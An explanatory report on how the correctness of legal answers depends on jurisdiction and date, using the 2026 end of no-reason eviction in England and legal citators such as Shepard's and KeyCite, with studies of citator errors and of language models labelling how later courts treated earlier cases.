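# Keeping AI assistants correct about rules that vary by place and change over time

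## Why can an answer about the law be right in one place or year and wrong in another?

Rules about renting, tax, benefits, employment and voting apply only within a territory and only for a time. Lawyers keep track of where each rule applies and since when. AI assistants (chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini) now take questions about these rules from people who may not say where they live or when the events happened. An assistant can guard against a wrong answer by looking up the law, asking the user for the place, or stating the place and date for which its answer holds.

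The answer to a legal question depends on the jurisdiction (the country, state, city or other territory whose rules apply) and the governing date (the date whose law applies). For example, a private landlord in England can evict a tenant without giving a reason if the notice is served on 30 April 2026, but not if it is served the next day. Wales allows such a notice on both days, while Scotland allows it on neither, at least for tenancies begun since December 2017.

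### Layers of government and of courts

One address usually lies in several jurisdictions. An American worker may be covered by a federal, a state and a city minimum wage, and the employer must pay the highest one that applies. In the United Kingdom, the Parliament in London makes housing law for England, the Welsh and Scottish parliaments make most of their own, and local councils add licensing rules.

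The layers can overlap within a single statute. The *Renters' Rights Act 2025* ended eviction without a reason by private landlords in England. Under section 145, a UK minister decides when most of the Act takes effect, while the Welsh Ministers decide for one chapter and the Scottish Ministers for another. The Welsh Government prepared its own order, as its *Explanatory Memorandum to The Renters' Rights Act 2025 (Commencement) (Wales) Order 2026* (2026) records. Part of the Act applies in Wales, where it outlaws certain kinds of discrimination against people looking for a home to rent. It is therefore wrong to say either that the Act does not apply in Wales or that it ended no-reason eviction there.

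Courts add to the rules by interpreting them, and the effect of their decisions also depends on place. A decision is binding on courts that must follow it, normally lower courts in the same hierarchy, and persuasive for courts that may adopt or ignore its reasoning. The Court of Appeal in London binds the county courts of England and Wales, which hear eviction claims, but the Scottish tribunal that hears evictions may treat the same judgment as only persuasive. Courts in the same system can also apply different statutes, as county courts in Bristol and Cardiff do with housing Acts. A decision can lose its binding force when a higher court overrules it, which lawyers check with a citator, a service that lists later references to a case.

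### How a rule begins and ends

A bill becomes law on enactment, which in the United Kingdom means Royal Assent, but it takes effect only on commencement, which can be years later. Parts of the same Act can also start on different dates, so whether the Act is in force depends on the part and the date in question. The government's roadmap, *Implementing the Renters' Rights Act 2025* (2025), gives an example. The Act received Royal Assent on 27 October 2025, and councils gained new powers of investigation on 27 December 2025. The new tenancy rules were to start on 1 May 2026 for private renting and in 2027 for social housing. Private landlords were expected to have to join an ombudsman scheme in 2028, and the government had proposed 2035 or 2037 for a new standard of repair. According to New Law Journal's *Civil way* (2026), ministers made the regulations that started the May rules only about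 a fortnight beforehand.

After a rule takes effect, a legislature may amend it, repeal it, or let it expire on an end date written into it. A legislature may also change a rule before it takes effect. As first passed, a Welsh Act of 2016 allowed landlords to end a rolling contract without a reason by giving two months' notice, known as a section 173 notice. An amending Act of 2021 raised the minimum to six months, with exceptions, as the *Renting Homes (Amendment) (Wales) Act 2021 Explanatory Notes* (2021) set out. The amendment passed before the 2016 scheme started in December 2022.

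The validity window of a version of a rule runs from the day it takes effect to the day another version replaces it or a repeal ends it. Knowing the window is not always enough, because legislatures rarely move everyone to a new rule at once. Transitional rules set out how a change applies to matters already under way, and saving provisions keep an old rule in force for some of them. In Wales, for example, two neighbours with the same landlord could have had different rights for some months. Rolling tenancies that the 2022 scheme converted into the new kind of contract kept a two-month notice period until 31 May 2023 and moved to six months the next day, according to Rent Smart Wales' *Possession under the Renting Homes (Wales) Act 2016* (2022), a guide from the body that licenses Welsh landlords.

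### Eviction without a stated reason in England, Wales and Scotland

Until 30 April 2026, a private landlord in England could give a tenant notice to leave under section 21 of the Housing Act 1988 without stating a reason. The landlord had to give at least two months' notice and to have met other duties, such as protecting the tenant's deposit. Since 1 May 2026, according to the government's guide *Repossessing your privately rented property after 1 May 2026*, a private landlord must use section 8 of the Act and prove a listed ground, such as rent arrears or an intention to sell.

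Section 146 of the *Renters' Rights Act 2025* converted existing tenancies to the new kind on the commencement date, without tenants having to sign anything. Under the Act's transitional rules, a section 21 notice served before 1 May stayed usable if the landlord went to court in time. The official guide for tenants, *Notices of possession served before 1 May 2026*, gives the usual deadline as six months from the notice or 31 July 2026, whichever came first. *How section 21 notices will be abolished* (2026), from the housing charity Shelter, gives the examples of a landlord who served notice on 18 January and had until 17 July, and one who served it on 5 April and had until 31 July, less than four months. Claims begun in time continue under the old law, and Shelter expected the last of them to run "potentially well into 2027". English courts can therefore still order a private tenant out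 without the landlord giving a reason, months after the repeal.

Two further groups in England are exceptions to the simple before-and-after account. Housing associations registered as social landlords can keep serving section 21 notices on tenants with assured shorthold tenancies, the type that section 21 covers, until the reform applies to them in 2027. Some tenants with older, stronger tenancies are also exempt from part of the new law. The Act created a ground for eviction for landlords who want to sell, but according to New Law Journal, a saving provision prevents its use against tenants whose assured tenancies began before 1 May 2026 and were not shorthold. The answer for those tenants depends on when the tenancy started, even if the notice is recent.

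Wales kept its no-reason notice. Senedd Research's *What does the Renters’ Rights Act 2025 mean for Wales?* (2025), a comparison by the Welsh Parliament's research service, says landlords must generally give six months' notice and may not serve it in the first six months, so a tenant who keeps to the contract has at least a year. In England, the minimum is also 12 months when a landlord wants to sell or move in. According to the English guide published on the day the law began, the landlord may serve notice during the first year as long as the date in it falls after the year is up. The Senedd Research comparison gives 16 months for England because it adds the four months' notice to the 12-month bar on evicting for those reasons.

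Scotland stopped landlords from ending new tenancies without a listed ground long before England did. The Law Society of Scotland's *Private residential tenancy in force from today* (2017) reported a new tenancy for all leases signed from 1 December 2017, which a landlord could end only on one of 18 grounds. The current official guidance, mygov.scot's *Eviction if you have a private residential tenancy*, says the landlord still needs a listed ground and must give 28 or 84 days' notice. All 18 grounds are discretionary, so the tribunal then decides whether eviction is reasonable, according to the Scottish Government's *Private residential tenancy* guide for tenants. Tenancies from before December 2017 follow older rules, under which a landlord can seek to recover a home simply because the tenancy has reached its end date, according to Fife Council's *Information for private landlords*.

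| Home and landlord | No-reason notice served in March 2026 | No-reason notice served in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| England, private landlord | Possible, if the landlord applied to court by 31 July 2026 | Not possible |
| England, registered social landlord, assured shorthold tenancy | Possible | Possible until the reform arrives in 2027 |
| Wales, private landlord | Possible, usually with six months' notice | Possible, usually with six months' notice |
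| Scotland, private tenancy begun on or after 1 December 2017 | Not possible | Not possible |
| Scotland, short assured tenancy begun earlier | Possible at the tenancy's end date | Possible at the tenancy's end date |

In June 2026, Nation.Cymru's *Wales lagging behind England on protections for renters, says FM* described Wales as the only nation in Great Britain where private landlords can evict without a reason. That is right for new tenancies, but it leaves out English eviction claims still in the courts and old Scottish tenancies, so it would mislead tenants in either group.

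### Three dates that are easy to confuse

A question about the law involves three dates: when the events happened, when the question is asked, and the currency date of the source used to answer it. The governing date, which determines which version of the law applies, is often the date of the events. The currency date is the date up to which the publisher says the source has been updated.

Suppose a tenant in Leeds received a section 21 notice on 5 April 2026 and asks about it on 20 August. Applying only the law of 20 August gives the wrong answer, because private landlords could no longer serve such notices by then. Shelter's *Check a section 21 notice is valid* lists two conditions, that the landlord served the notice before 1 May and applied to court before 1 August. The tenant has said when the notice arrived but not whether or when the landlord applied to court, so a careful adviser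 would ask.

An older source can be more useful than a newer one. Shelter's article on the end of section 21 dates from February 2026, before the new law started, but it would still have helped the Leeds tenant in August because it sets out the deadlines in advance. The official guide for landlords of 1 May 2026 is newer, but its account of the current law would mislead a reader who missed its pointer to separate guidance for earlier notices. Sometimes, though, a difference of a few hours matters. According to govdiff's *Notices of possession served before 1 May 2026* (2026), a third-party record of edits to government web pages, the official guide for tenants changed just after midnight on 1 August. It had explained how a landlord could still apply to court, but the new text said it was too late, except in some rent-arrears cases in which the tenant had a "breathing space", a temporary legal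 pause on debts.

### The errors that follow

The simplest error is to apply the law of the wrong place, as when an assistant tells a tenant in Cardiff that the landlord must prove a ground for eviction. This can happen when the assistant relies on a default jurisdiction, the place whose rules it applies when the user has named none. A similar error is to state a local rule as if it were universal, such as "landlords need a reason to evict". That sentence may be correct for the person who asked, but because it names no place, a reader in Wales cannot tell that it does not apply there.

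The other errors concern time. A stale answer applies a rule that is no longer in force on the governing date. An assistant gives one if it tells a private tenant in Manchester with a notice from June 2026 that the landlord need only give two months' warning and no reason. The opposite error is to apply a rule that is not yet in force. The ban on section 21 notices had been enacted by November 2025 but did not yet protect any tenants, and in December 2026 it still does not protect housing association tenants in England. An assistant may also treat a proposal as law. In July 2026 the Welsh Government (2026) announced plans to restrict no-fault evictions, and Senedd Research's *A “first phase of legislation”* (2026) places those limits later in the parliamentary term, so an assistant would be wrong to say that tenants already have this protection.

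The last error is applying a new rule to old events. An assistant would make this error if it told the Leeds tenant, "section 21 no longer exists, so you can ignore the notice". This is probably the most dangerous of these errors in the eviction example, because the premise is nearly true and a tenant who followed the advice could lose their home. The accelerated court procedure for section 21 claims usually involves no hearing. The tenant has 14 days to return a defence form, and according to the official guide, this is likely to be the only chance to contest the claim.

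Recency bias is the habit of preferring the newest version of a rule when an older one applies. A system with this bias gives fewer outdated answers but more often uses a new rule where the old one applies, so a test that counts only outdated answers will make the system look more accurate than it is.

### Answering from memory and answering from documents

A language model, the kind of program behind these assistants, can answer from what it learned in training. Its knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. For a model with a cutoff in December 2025, that data would include decades of writing that treats section 21 as current law, mixed with several years of writing about plans to abolish it. It could not include whether the change started on time, because ministers had not yet made the regulations. A cutoff also doesn't guarantee that the training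 data is up to date to that point. A publisher who states that a statute is up to date to 1 December has checked the text against later amendments, but nobody has done this for a model's training data, which contains both old and new versions. A model with a cutoff after May 2026 would still have the older text in its training data, and there is probably far more of it.

Retrieval means fetching documents when a question is asked and giving them to the model to answer from. Web search retrieves from the open internet, while other systems search a fixed collection, such as a database of statutes. Either can supply law made after the model's training cutoff. The answer then depends on which documents the search returns, which place and date each covers, and whether the model takes that into account. For example, a copy of the government's guidance *Ending a tenancy* from before May 2026 sets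 out the new rules for landlords, with a note at the top that they apply from 1 May and that readers who want the current law should look elsewhere. Search systems often give a model passages rather than whole pages, so a search in March 2026 could have returned a passage without that note. The passage would have been official, recent and about the right country, but it would have described a law that was not yet in force.

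## How do lawyers check that a court decision still counts?

The text of a judgment does not change when a later court rejects it, and it cites only older cases, so a lawyer cannot tell from reading it whether it still counts. Lawyers built indexes to deal with this problem. *Mastering the Lawless Science of Our Law* (Ogden, 1993), a history of those indexes, quotes one compiler's explanation from 1857: "no case can refer to future cases which then have no existence".

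A citator takes an older case and lists the later cases that cite it, with a label for how each later court treated it. The two main American citators are Shepard's, from the publisher LexisNexis, and KeyCite, part of Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. Bloomberg Law, a newer rival, has one called BCite.

### From pasted slips to databases

Simon Greenleaf, a lawyer in Maine in the early nineteenth century, based an argument on an English decision and learned in the courtroom that a later court had overruled it. In 1821 he published a list of about 600 cases that courts had overruled, doubted or limited, with blank pages bound in so that owners could add more. The third edition, in 1840, listed 3,000. Greenleaf's friend Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice, had proposed a code for such lists in 1818, with D for a doubted case and O for an overruled one.

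The modern service is named after Frank Shepard, a law-book salesman in Chicago. The company says he published his first list, which covered Illinois cases, in 1873, though Ogden found evidence for 1875. He printed his lists on gummed paper, which an office boy could cut up and paste in the margins beside the old cases. The strips gave only volume and page numbers, so the lawyer had to look up every later case to learn whether it helped or hurt. Other indexes were better. Robert Desty's 1878 index gave the point of law and one of thirteen letter codes for the effect. But most compilers published one volume and moved on, while Shepard sold updates. Klemp-Skirvin's *Shepardizing citation research* also credits the updates with putting him ahead. A list of later cases goes out of date as courts decide new ones, so lawyers had good reason to prefer a plain list that was kept current. By 1903,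 three years after Shepard's death, his company had added letters for the effect of each later case and small numbers for the point it concerned.

Computers made the pasting unnecessary. LexisNexis' parent company bought Shepard's in 1996, according to Dewey B Strategic, a blog on the legal information business. KeyCite appeared in the autumn of 1997, and Shepard's left Westlaw in July 1999 (Liebert, 1999, *New Shepard's vs. KeyCite*). Bloomberg Law opened in December 2009 with its own citator, later named BCite. In a review a few weeks later, the legal technology blog LawNext (2010) described an icon showing the case's status, a graphical summary of later citations and a button that opened the case's history on appeal.

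### From a citation to a flag

Suppose a lawyer wants to rely on the 1935 decision *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. In that case, the US Supreme Court held that Congress could stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission, a business regulator, without a good reason. The lawyer types the decision's citation, 295 U.S. 602 (page 602 in volume 295 of the Court's official reports), into a citator.

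The publisher has already collected the later documents that cite the case. *The Great Citator Debate* (Szymczak, 1999), an account of a public contest between the two big services, describes how KeyCite's staff worked at the time. New judgments went onto Westlaw at once. Editors added the lawsuit's history within about four hours and aimed to label the judgment's comments on other cases within a day or two, though a landmark ruling could take four days. A program moved judgments that were likely to reject an earlier case to the top of the pile. It was right about half the time, and the editors still read everything.

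Next, the citator separates the case's own appeals from what courts said about it in other lawsuits. A single ruling can belong in both places. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the same commission, without giving any of the reasons that the law allows. A lower court relied on *Humphrey's Executor* that summer and found the dismissal unlawful. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that it was lawful, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). That ruling is direct history for the lower court's decision, because it is a later stage of the same lawsuit. It is a citing reference for *Humphrey's Executor*, because it is a comment by a court deciding a different dispute. Reversing a decision on appeal changes who wins that lawsuit, while overruling an older case changes the rule for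 everyone else but not who won the older case.

An editor then reads the comment and labels it. The choice is easy here because Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, "If anything more is left of Humphrey's, we overrule it" (Schonfeld, 2026, *Supreme Court strengthens Trump's firing power at independent agencies*). The words "anything more" allude to earlier rulings that had already narrowed the case, such as *Seila Law v. CFPB* in 2020. A lawyer checking *Humphrey's Executor* in the autumn of 2025 would have found both those rulings and the lower court that still followed it.

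Shepard's editors choose labels from a fixed list, which LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal Indicators and Analysis Phrases* defines. KeyCite's labels stay closer to the later court's wording.

| Label | What the later court did | Colour in Shepard's |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | Changed the outcome of the same lawsuit on appeal | Red |
| Overruled | Expressly rejected all or part of the older case | Red |
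| Abrogated | Departed from the case in effect, without saying so | Red |
| Questioned | Doubted that the case still holds, because of a later ruling or statute | Orange |
| Criticized | Disagreed with it, perhaps without the power to change its force | Yellow |
| Distinguished | Found the facts or the legal issue different | Yellow |
| Explained | Interpreted or clarified it | Blue |
| Followed | Relied on it as binding or persuasive | Green |

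Lawyers call the entries from "reversed" to "distinguished" "negative treatment", but a court that distinguishes a case may leave it as strong as before for disputes with similar facts.

Finally, the citator reduces the list to one signal beside the case name. In KeyCite, a red flag means that at least one point of law in the case is "no longer good law", according to Thomson Reuters' *About KeyCite Status Flags*. A yellow flag means the case has some negative history but has not been reversed or overruled.

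*Humphrey's Executor* now meets the definition of a red flag, and the 2026 ruling shows that the flag concerns the point people cite the case for. Every court in the country must follow the Supreme Court on the president's powers, so the lawyer has to drop the argument. But a state court deciding whether a governor can dismiss a state official under the state's own constitution can still adopt the 1935 decision's reasoning.

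American courts usually apply a new ruling to disputes that are still open, even if the events happened before the old case was overruled. Slaughter lost her post fifteen months before the ruling, while *Humphrey's Executor* still stood, and the Court applied its new view to her anyway. The English eviction reform, by contrast, has transitional rules for earlier notices.

### Which point, and whose court?

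Much of a red-flagged case is often still valid, so Thomson Reuters warns law students not to simply ignore such cases. Some versions of Westlaw now show a red and white striped flag for a case that a court has overruled only in part.

A yellow flag can hide a partial overruling, as it did for *Mulhall v. Advance Security*, a 1994 decision by the federal appeals court in Atlanta. For *Yellow Flag Fever*, Kirschenfeld (2016) looked the case up in three citators. KeyCite showed a yellow flag and 14 negative references, the most severe being a later case that "declined to follow" *Mulhall*. Shepard's showed a yellow triangle and eight negative references, and described that same later case as having "criticized" *Mulhall*. Bad Law Bot, an automated citator from the company Fastcase, found only two negative references, but one showed that the Atlanta court had itself overruled *Mulhall* "on other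 grounds" in *Manders v. Lee* (2003).

"On other grounds" means on a point other than the one the later judge was citing. That judge was citing a footnote in *Mulhall*, so a lawyer who needs the same footnote has some assurance that it was not overruled. A lawyer who needs any other passage has to read *Manders* to find out which point the court rejected. Neither lawyer would have learned of the overruling from the two yellow signals.

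Whether a rejection matters also depends on where the reader is. In 1982 a federal trial court in Illinois held in *United States v. Dorfman* that an application to tap a phone should be judged by the state of mind of the officer who swears to it, not that of the government as a whole. In 1998 a federal trial court in Massachusetts rejected this and treated the officer as speaking for all the government's agents. KeyCite put a yellow flag on *Dorfman* with the label "rejected by". Lawyers in Boston and Chicago see the same flag. A lawyer in Boston should expect trouble relying on the case, but in Chicago it has the same force as before, because a trial court in Massachusetts binds nobody there.

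The words courts use about earlier decisions can differ in meaning from state to state. Szymczak points out that "disapproved of" can amount to overruling in California, but a reader from New York might take it for mild criticism.

### Filtering by court and by date

Citators let a researcher narrow a long list by court, date and headnote (an editor's numbered summary of one point in the case). It makes sense to start with the courts that bind the one hearing the dispute, which for a question of federal law in Chicago are the Supreme Court and the federal appeals court for the region. The researcher reads every negative entry from those courts on the point at issue, because a single one can defeat the argument. The researcher then removes the filter and looks at the other courts, whose criticism isn't binding but may persuade a judge. Clio, a legal software company, similarly advises researchers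 to compare the citing court's level and jurisdiction with their own when another court has questioned a case.

The filter has to match the law that governs the dispute, which may not be the law of the place where the lawyer works. When a federal court in Ohio decides a contract dispute under Illinois law, it must follow the Illinois Supreme Court, so a researcher who filters for Ohio will get the wrong list of decisions. A filter can also be too narrow. Someone who selects only Texas courts may miss a U.S. Supreme Court ruling that overrides them.

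Date filters work well for finding what has changed since the last check, but less well for reconstructing the law on an earlier day. A list cut off at March 2025 would show the status of *Humphrey's Executor* when Slaughter lost her job, but not the rule that decided her case.

### Losing force without a mention

A citator depends on later courts naming the old case, which they do not always do. Even when they name it, they may avoid the word "overrule". An 1857 index listed a case as overruled only if the court had used that term, and Shepard's adopted a similar policy. As a result, Ogden noted in 1993, Shepard's still did not mark *Plessy v. Ferguson* as overruled. That 1896 decision allowed racial segregation, and the Supreme Court had rejected its doctrine for public schools in 1954. The current label "abrogated" fits cases that a court has rejected in effect but not in words.

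A ruling can also remove the basis of many decisions at once. In the early 1970s, several decisions, including *Brandenburger v. Thompson* from the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted that a court could award lawyers' fees to people whose lawsuits enforced an important public policy. In 1975 the Supreme Court rejected this "private attorney general" theory for federal courts in *Alyeska Pipeline*. Later that year a trial court in Ohio listed *Brandenburger* among the decisions that had relied on the theory. Shepard's labelled the Ohio passage "questioned", and KeyCite labelled it "disagreed with".

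Kirschenfeld considers only the first label accurate, because the Ohio court was reporting what the Supreme Court had done, not giving its own opinion. A lawyer in California who saw that an Ohio trial court "disagreed with" *Brandenburger* could reasonably ignore it as the view of a distant court, and would then rely on a theory that no federal court could still apply. In 1976 Congress passed an Act that let courts award fees in civil-rights suits, so a lawyer asking about fees after that needed the Act, regardless of what the citator showed for the case.

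Software now looks for some of the decisions that an overruling weakens without mentioning them. In 2018 Westlaw added an orange icon, called Overruling Risk, to mark cases that rely on a case a court has since overruled. Orange brackets mark the paragraphs most at risk, according to Thomson Reuters' *KeyCite Overruling Risk*. The ruling on *Humphrey's Executor* should leave many decisions to check. It stands to affect roughly two dozen agencies, according to Schonfeld, and older decisions about their officials may rest on the 1935 case even if the Supreme Court never mentioned them. The icon can't show whether such a decision is still good law, because other reasons may support it.

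Even if no court overrules a decision, legislation can leave it with little practical effect. In *Trecarrell House v Rouncefield* (2020), the Court of Appeal in London allowed a landlord who had supplied a gas safety certificate late to use section 21, the no-reason eviction procedure. Since section 21 ended for private landlords, the decision has mattered only to claims already under way and to social landlords. Shepard's "questioned" label covers decisions that legislation has undercut, but it appears only after a later court has remarked on the problem. Lawyers therefore check the statute separately.

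A case without a flag may still be bad law. Perhaps nobody has cited it, the editors have not yet reached the ruling that rejects it, or the statute behind it has changed. The University of Cincinnati College of Law's *Understanding KeyCite and Shepard's Symbols on Westlaw and Lexis* therefore goes too far in telling students that a case without a flag "is still good law". Citators also have gaps in coverage. For example, Cert, a newer citator from Clio that combines AI with human editors, does not review decisions of trial courts. Kirschenfeld concludes that a citator cannot by itself establish that a case is bad law, let alone that it is good law.

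### Citators in Canada, New Zealand and Britain

The Canadian version of KeyCite takes jurisdiction into account when it flags a case. According to Thomson Reuters' *KeyCite flags and icons for cases*, a case gets a red flag if a higher court reverses it, a later court overrules it, or a court "within the same jurisdiction" or the Supreme Court of Canada does not follow it. An Ontario court that declines to follow an earlier Ontario decision can therefore turn that decision's flag red, while in the American version "declined to follow" can leave a case with a yellow flag. In Canada, a yellow flag may also mean only that the publisher's editors have not yet analysed a new comment on the case.

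According to *Using Case Citators*, an open textbook from the CAUL OER Collective, a yellow symbol in New Zealand can mark a decision that a later court merely explained. Shepard's treats such an explanation as neutral. A lawyer who moves between countries therefore has to relearn the colours, even when using the same brand of citator.

The research service vLex puts a flag beside the name of an American case. For British and Irish cases, it instead colours each later decision in a tab that lists where courts have cited the case. According to vLex's *How to Analyze Case Authority and Precedent*, green marks a decision that followed or affirmed the case, red marks one that overruled or reversed it, and yellow marks one that distinguished it. Negative entries appear at the top. Colouring each decision separately suits a country with several legal systems, because the reader can see which court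 made each decision.

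## How often do citators err, and can language models do their work?

A citator's label records how an editor read one passage in a later judgment, and the editor can overlook or misread that passage. In a 2018 article for the *Law Library Journal*, Paul Hellyer, a reference librarian at William & Mary Law School, measured how often this happens. In his sample, Shepard's and KeyCite missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two thirds. Some legal AI products now show citator signals beside the cases in their answers, so these errors can reach people who have never opened a citator. Researchers have used Hellyer's data to test whether a language model could do the editor's job.

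### Seventy-three decisions in three citators

Hellyer began with 73 decisions that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, published in January 1984. He looked them up in the three citators and listed every later case that at least one citator marked as negative. This gave him 357 pairs of an older and a later case, which he called citing relationships. He then read each later opinion and compared his assessment with the citators' labels.

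The citators rarely agreed. All three showed negative treatment in only 53 of the 357 relationships (15%), according to Kristina Niedringhaus's review for Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend new work. They agreed in substance on the type of treatment in 40 (11%), according to Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026), which quotes Hellyer at length. Filevine has a competing citator to promote, but the figures are Hellyer's.

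Some of the errors were omissions, in which the citator missed the negative treatment. These omissions tended to involve unpublished opinions, which usually bind no other court, so Hellyer thought they might do lawyers less harm. The rest were wrong labels, such as "distinguished" for a case that the later court had overruled. A lawyer who sees that label can find the later case in the citator but has little reason to open it. Hellyer concluded that all three companies had more trouble interpreting the later cases than finding them.

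His sample included four cases that the US Supreme Court later overruled. Each citator gave at least one of them a label other than "overruled," and one did so for three. BCite made the most errors overall, but the ranking was less clear for the most serious errors.

Mistakes about these cases also led to mistakes about others. Suppose the Supreme Court overrules a case, but an editor records it as "distinguished." If a trial court later remarks that the case is no longer law, the next editor finds nothing in the record to support the remark and may file it as ordinary criticism. Westlaw's Overruling Risk icon, which marks cases that rely on an overruled one, would presumably fail too, because it depends on the first label being correct.

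Hellyer's error rates cover only negative treatments, so they do not mean that a third of all signals are wrong. The rates may also be too low, because the sample left out any negative treatment that all three citators missed. The older cases all came from one court and one month, and the publishers have had eight years to improve their products.

Hellyer showed his results to the three companies before publication, and his article describes and answers some of their criticisms. For readers who distrusted his reading of the cases, he also gave an argument that holds even if they would have labelled many of the cases differently. For almost 90% of the negative labels, at least one citator contradicted another. If nobody can settle such conflicts objectively, he argued, the labels are only opinions, yet the companies present them as fact.

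The filters that narrow a citator's list to one point of law have a similar problem. Susan Nevelow Mart, a law librarian at the University of Colorado, took headnotes from 90 cases and compared the later cases that Shepard's and KeyCite listed for them. According to Filevine's letter, the overlap was 33%. 42% of Shepard's results were relevant and missing from KeyCite's list, and 31% of KeyCite's results were relevant and missing from Shepard's. A lawyer who filters by headnote in only one service will therefore miss useful cases that the other lists.

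### Two smaller tests and a publisher's own

Citators do much better when the later court uses plain words. NJLLA's *Three citators*, a short report on the website of New Jersey's law librarians, searched Westlaw for "we disapprove" and collected 30 state cases that a later court had at least partly rejected. Shepard's flagged the rejection in 29. KeyCite gave 27 a red flag for it and labelled two more "distinguished". Bloomberg's BCite gave only six a red symbol, and for 18 it recorded the rejection as positive treatment. A second check in August 2011 found that Bloomberg had changed five of those 18 to "overruled in part", but had wrongly changed another case from "criticized" to positive.

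The thirtieth case in KeyCite, *D.Y.F.S. v. R.G.*, had a red flag only because another court mentioned in 2010 that it had been overruled. BCite marked the case as negative for the same reason. KeyCite listed the overruling decision itself as a mere citation, and BCite did not list it at all. A lawyer who checked before that mention would probably have seen no warning.

Kirschenfeld studied harder cases in the article that includes the *Mulhall* and *Brandenburger* examples. He started from the output of Fastcase's Bad Law Bot, which at the time only searched judgments for stock phrases such as "overruled on other grounds". Fastcase staff had checked 3,800 of the bot's negative cases against KeyCite, which showed a red flag for 3,465, a yellow flag for 227 and no flag for 108. The phrase search had therefore found about a hundred possible gaps in an edited citator, though some may have been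 the bot's mistakes.

Kirschenfeld then took 116 of the yellow-flag cases whose only negative entries came from other lawsuits. For 31 of them, Shepard's and KeyCite listed the same later case as the most negative. Their labels were the same or nearly the same in 14, and he read the other 17. Shepard's label was accurate in 11 of those and KeyCite's in nine. A lawyer who checked both services would have seen at least one accurate label in 15 of the 17.

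These numbers are too small to rank the two products, as Kirschenfeld acknowledges. He also had to write his own definitions for KeyCite's labels because the company publishes none. He had worked for Fastcase, and an earlier version of the article won a student prize that LexisNexis co-sponsored.

LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal vs. Westlaw KeyCite* (2026) is a much larger comparison of the company's own product with its rival's. It covers the first 1,000 cases from 2004 to 2024 that appeared in both databases in a search for "admissibility of evidence". Shepard's showed a red signal for 2.6% of them and KeyCite for 2.4%. Shepard's showed a signal of some kind for 98.7%, while KeyCite flagged 22.7%. Most of that gap comes from Shepard's blue and green signals for analysis and approval, which have no equivalent among KeyCite's flags.

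The company counted signals and did not test whether they were right. The nearly equal totals are also weak evidence that the services agree, because the 26 cases marked red in one might not include the 24 marked red in the other. Kirschenfeld drew his sample from cases with yellow flags in KeyCite, and Shepard's gave 52 of the sampled cases a red signal. Some of those red signals came from appeals in the same lawsuit, which KeyCite had not recorded.

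### Asking a language model for the label

Hellyer shared his annotations with Demir and Canbaz, two computer scientists at the University at Albany. For *Validate Your Authority* (2026), they left out the 28 relationships that he considered ambiguous and found the later court's full opinion for 239 of the rest in CourtListener, a free database of judgments. They asked four models to label what the later court had done to the older case. If Hellyer had accepted more than one label, any of them counted as correct.

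Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest with five broad labels, at 79.1%, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored highest with the detailed labels that citators use, at 67.7%. Both scores are less impressive than they look, because about two thirds of the sample belonged to one broad group, "limited or distinguished". A program that gave every case that label would have scored 65% on the broad labels, and one that always chose "distinguished" would have scored about 55% on the detailed labels.

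The published rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash convert into these counts:

| Broad label | Relationships with this label | Found by the model | Wrongly given this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalidated (overruled, reversed and similar) | 30 | 21 | 4 |
| Criticized or questioned | 49 | 27 | 7 |
| Limited or distinguished | 156 | 124 | 7 |
| Conflict noted | 16 | 12 | 22 |
| Neutral | 10 | 5 | 10 |

The first row matters most to a lawyer. The model found 21 of the 30 cases in which the later court had overruled or reversed the older decision or recognised that it had lost its force, and gave the other nine a milder label. Its recall, the share of true examples it found, was 0.70.

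The detailed labels were even harder. GPT-5-mini found two of the six cases labeled "overruled", four of the 36 labeled "criticized" and none of the nine labeled "questioned". "Questioned" was the label that showed *Brandenburger* had lost its basis in a Supreme Court ruling.

Some of these errors are debatable. In one case, a court complained that the rule in *In re Matthews* produced unfair results and refused to apply it. The model labeled this "criticized or questioned", while the official label was "not followed". Demir and Canbaz accept that both are defensible. Another error was a plain misreading. A court corrected only a claimant's overly broad reading of *Kail v. Heckler*, but the model described the court as narrowing *Kail* itself.

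To separate bad errors from harmless ones, Demir and Canbaz placed the five broad labels on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (invalidated) and measured how far each answer was from the true label. Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 0.39 points on average, and more than half its answers were exactly right. The average can still hide dangerous errors on overruled cases, which made up only about an eighth of the sample.

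The models had an easier task than Shepard's and KeyCite, so their 79% does not show that they have caught up with the citators, which got two thirds right. The citators had to find the negative passages among all the later cases, whereas the models were given pairs of cases that a citator had already singled out. The paper describes the rest of the set-up inconsistently. Its methods section says the models were given only the paragraphs about the older case, which would have made the task easier still, but its closing discussion says they were given the full opinion.

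The sample also contained only ten neutral citations, and the model mislabeled half of them. In a working citator, where many references are neutral, false alarms at that rate would make the real warnings hard to find. But ten examples are too few to establish the rate, and Demir and Canbaz suspect that the models chose the neutral label less often because most of the labels they were offered were negative.

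The researchers chose models partly based on which companies gave them research credits. Two of the four were small, cheap versions, and all date from 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do.

### Finding the overruled case in a full opinion

Older tests made the job look nearly solved, but they left out the step of finding the relevant sentence. In one task from *LegalBench* (2023), a large collection of legal tasks for language models, the model reads a short excerpt and decides whether it overrules an earlier decision. *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025) reports that models can do this very well after training on 2,000 such sentences.

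Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave models the whole opinion instead. They used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which a majority had explicitly said it was overruling the older decision. Half of the overruling opinions were longer than 17,600 words. When asked which case or cases the Court had overruled, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right for 73% of the pairs and GPT-5 for 71%. Three other models scored between 1% and 33%.

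An answer counted as correct only if it named every overruled case. In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), for example, the Court overruled two decisions about evidence of a murder's effect on the victim's family, and one model named only the later one. Other wrong answers named a case that the opinion only mentioned, or one that did not appear in it. One model answered that a 1914 opinion had overruled a decision from 1925.

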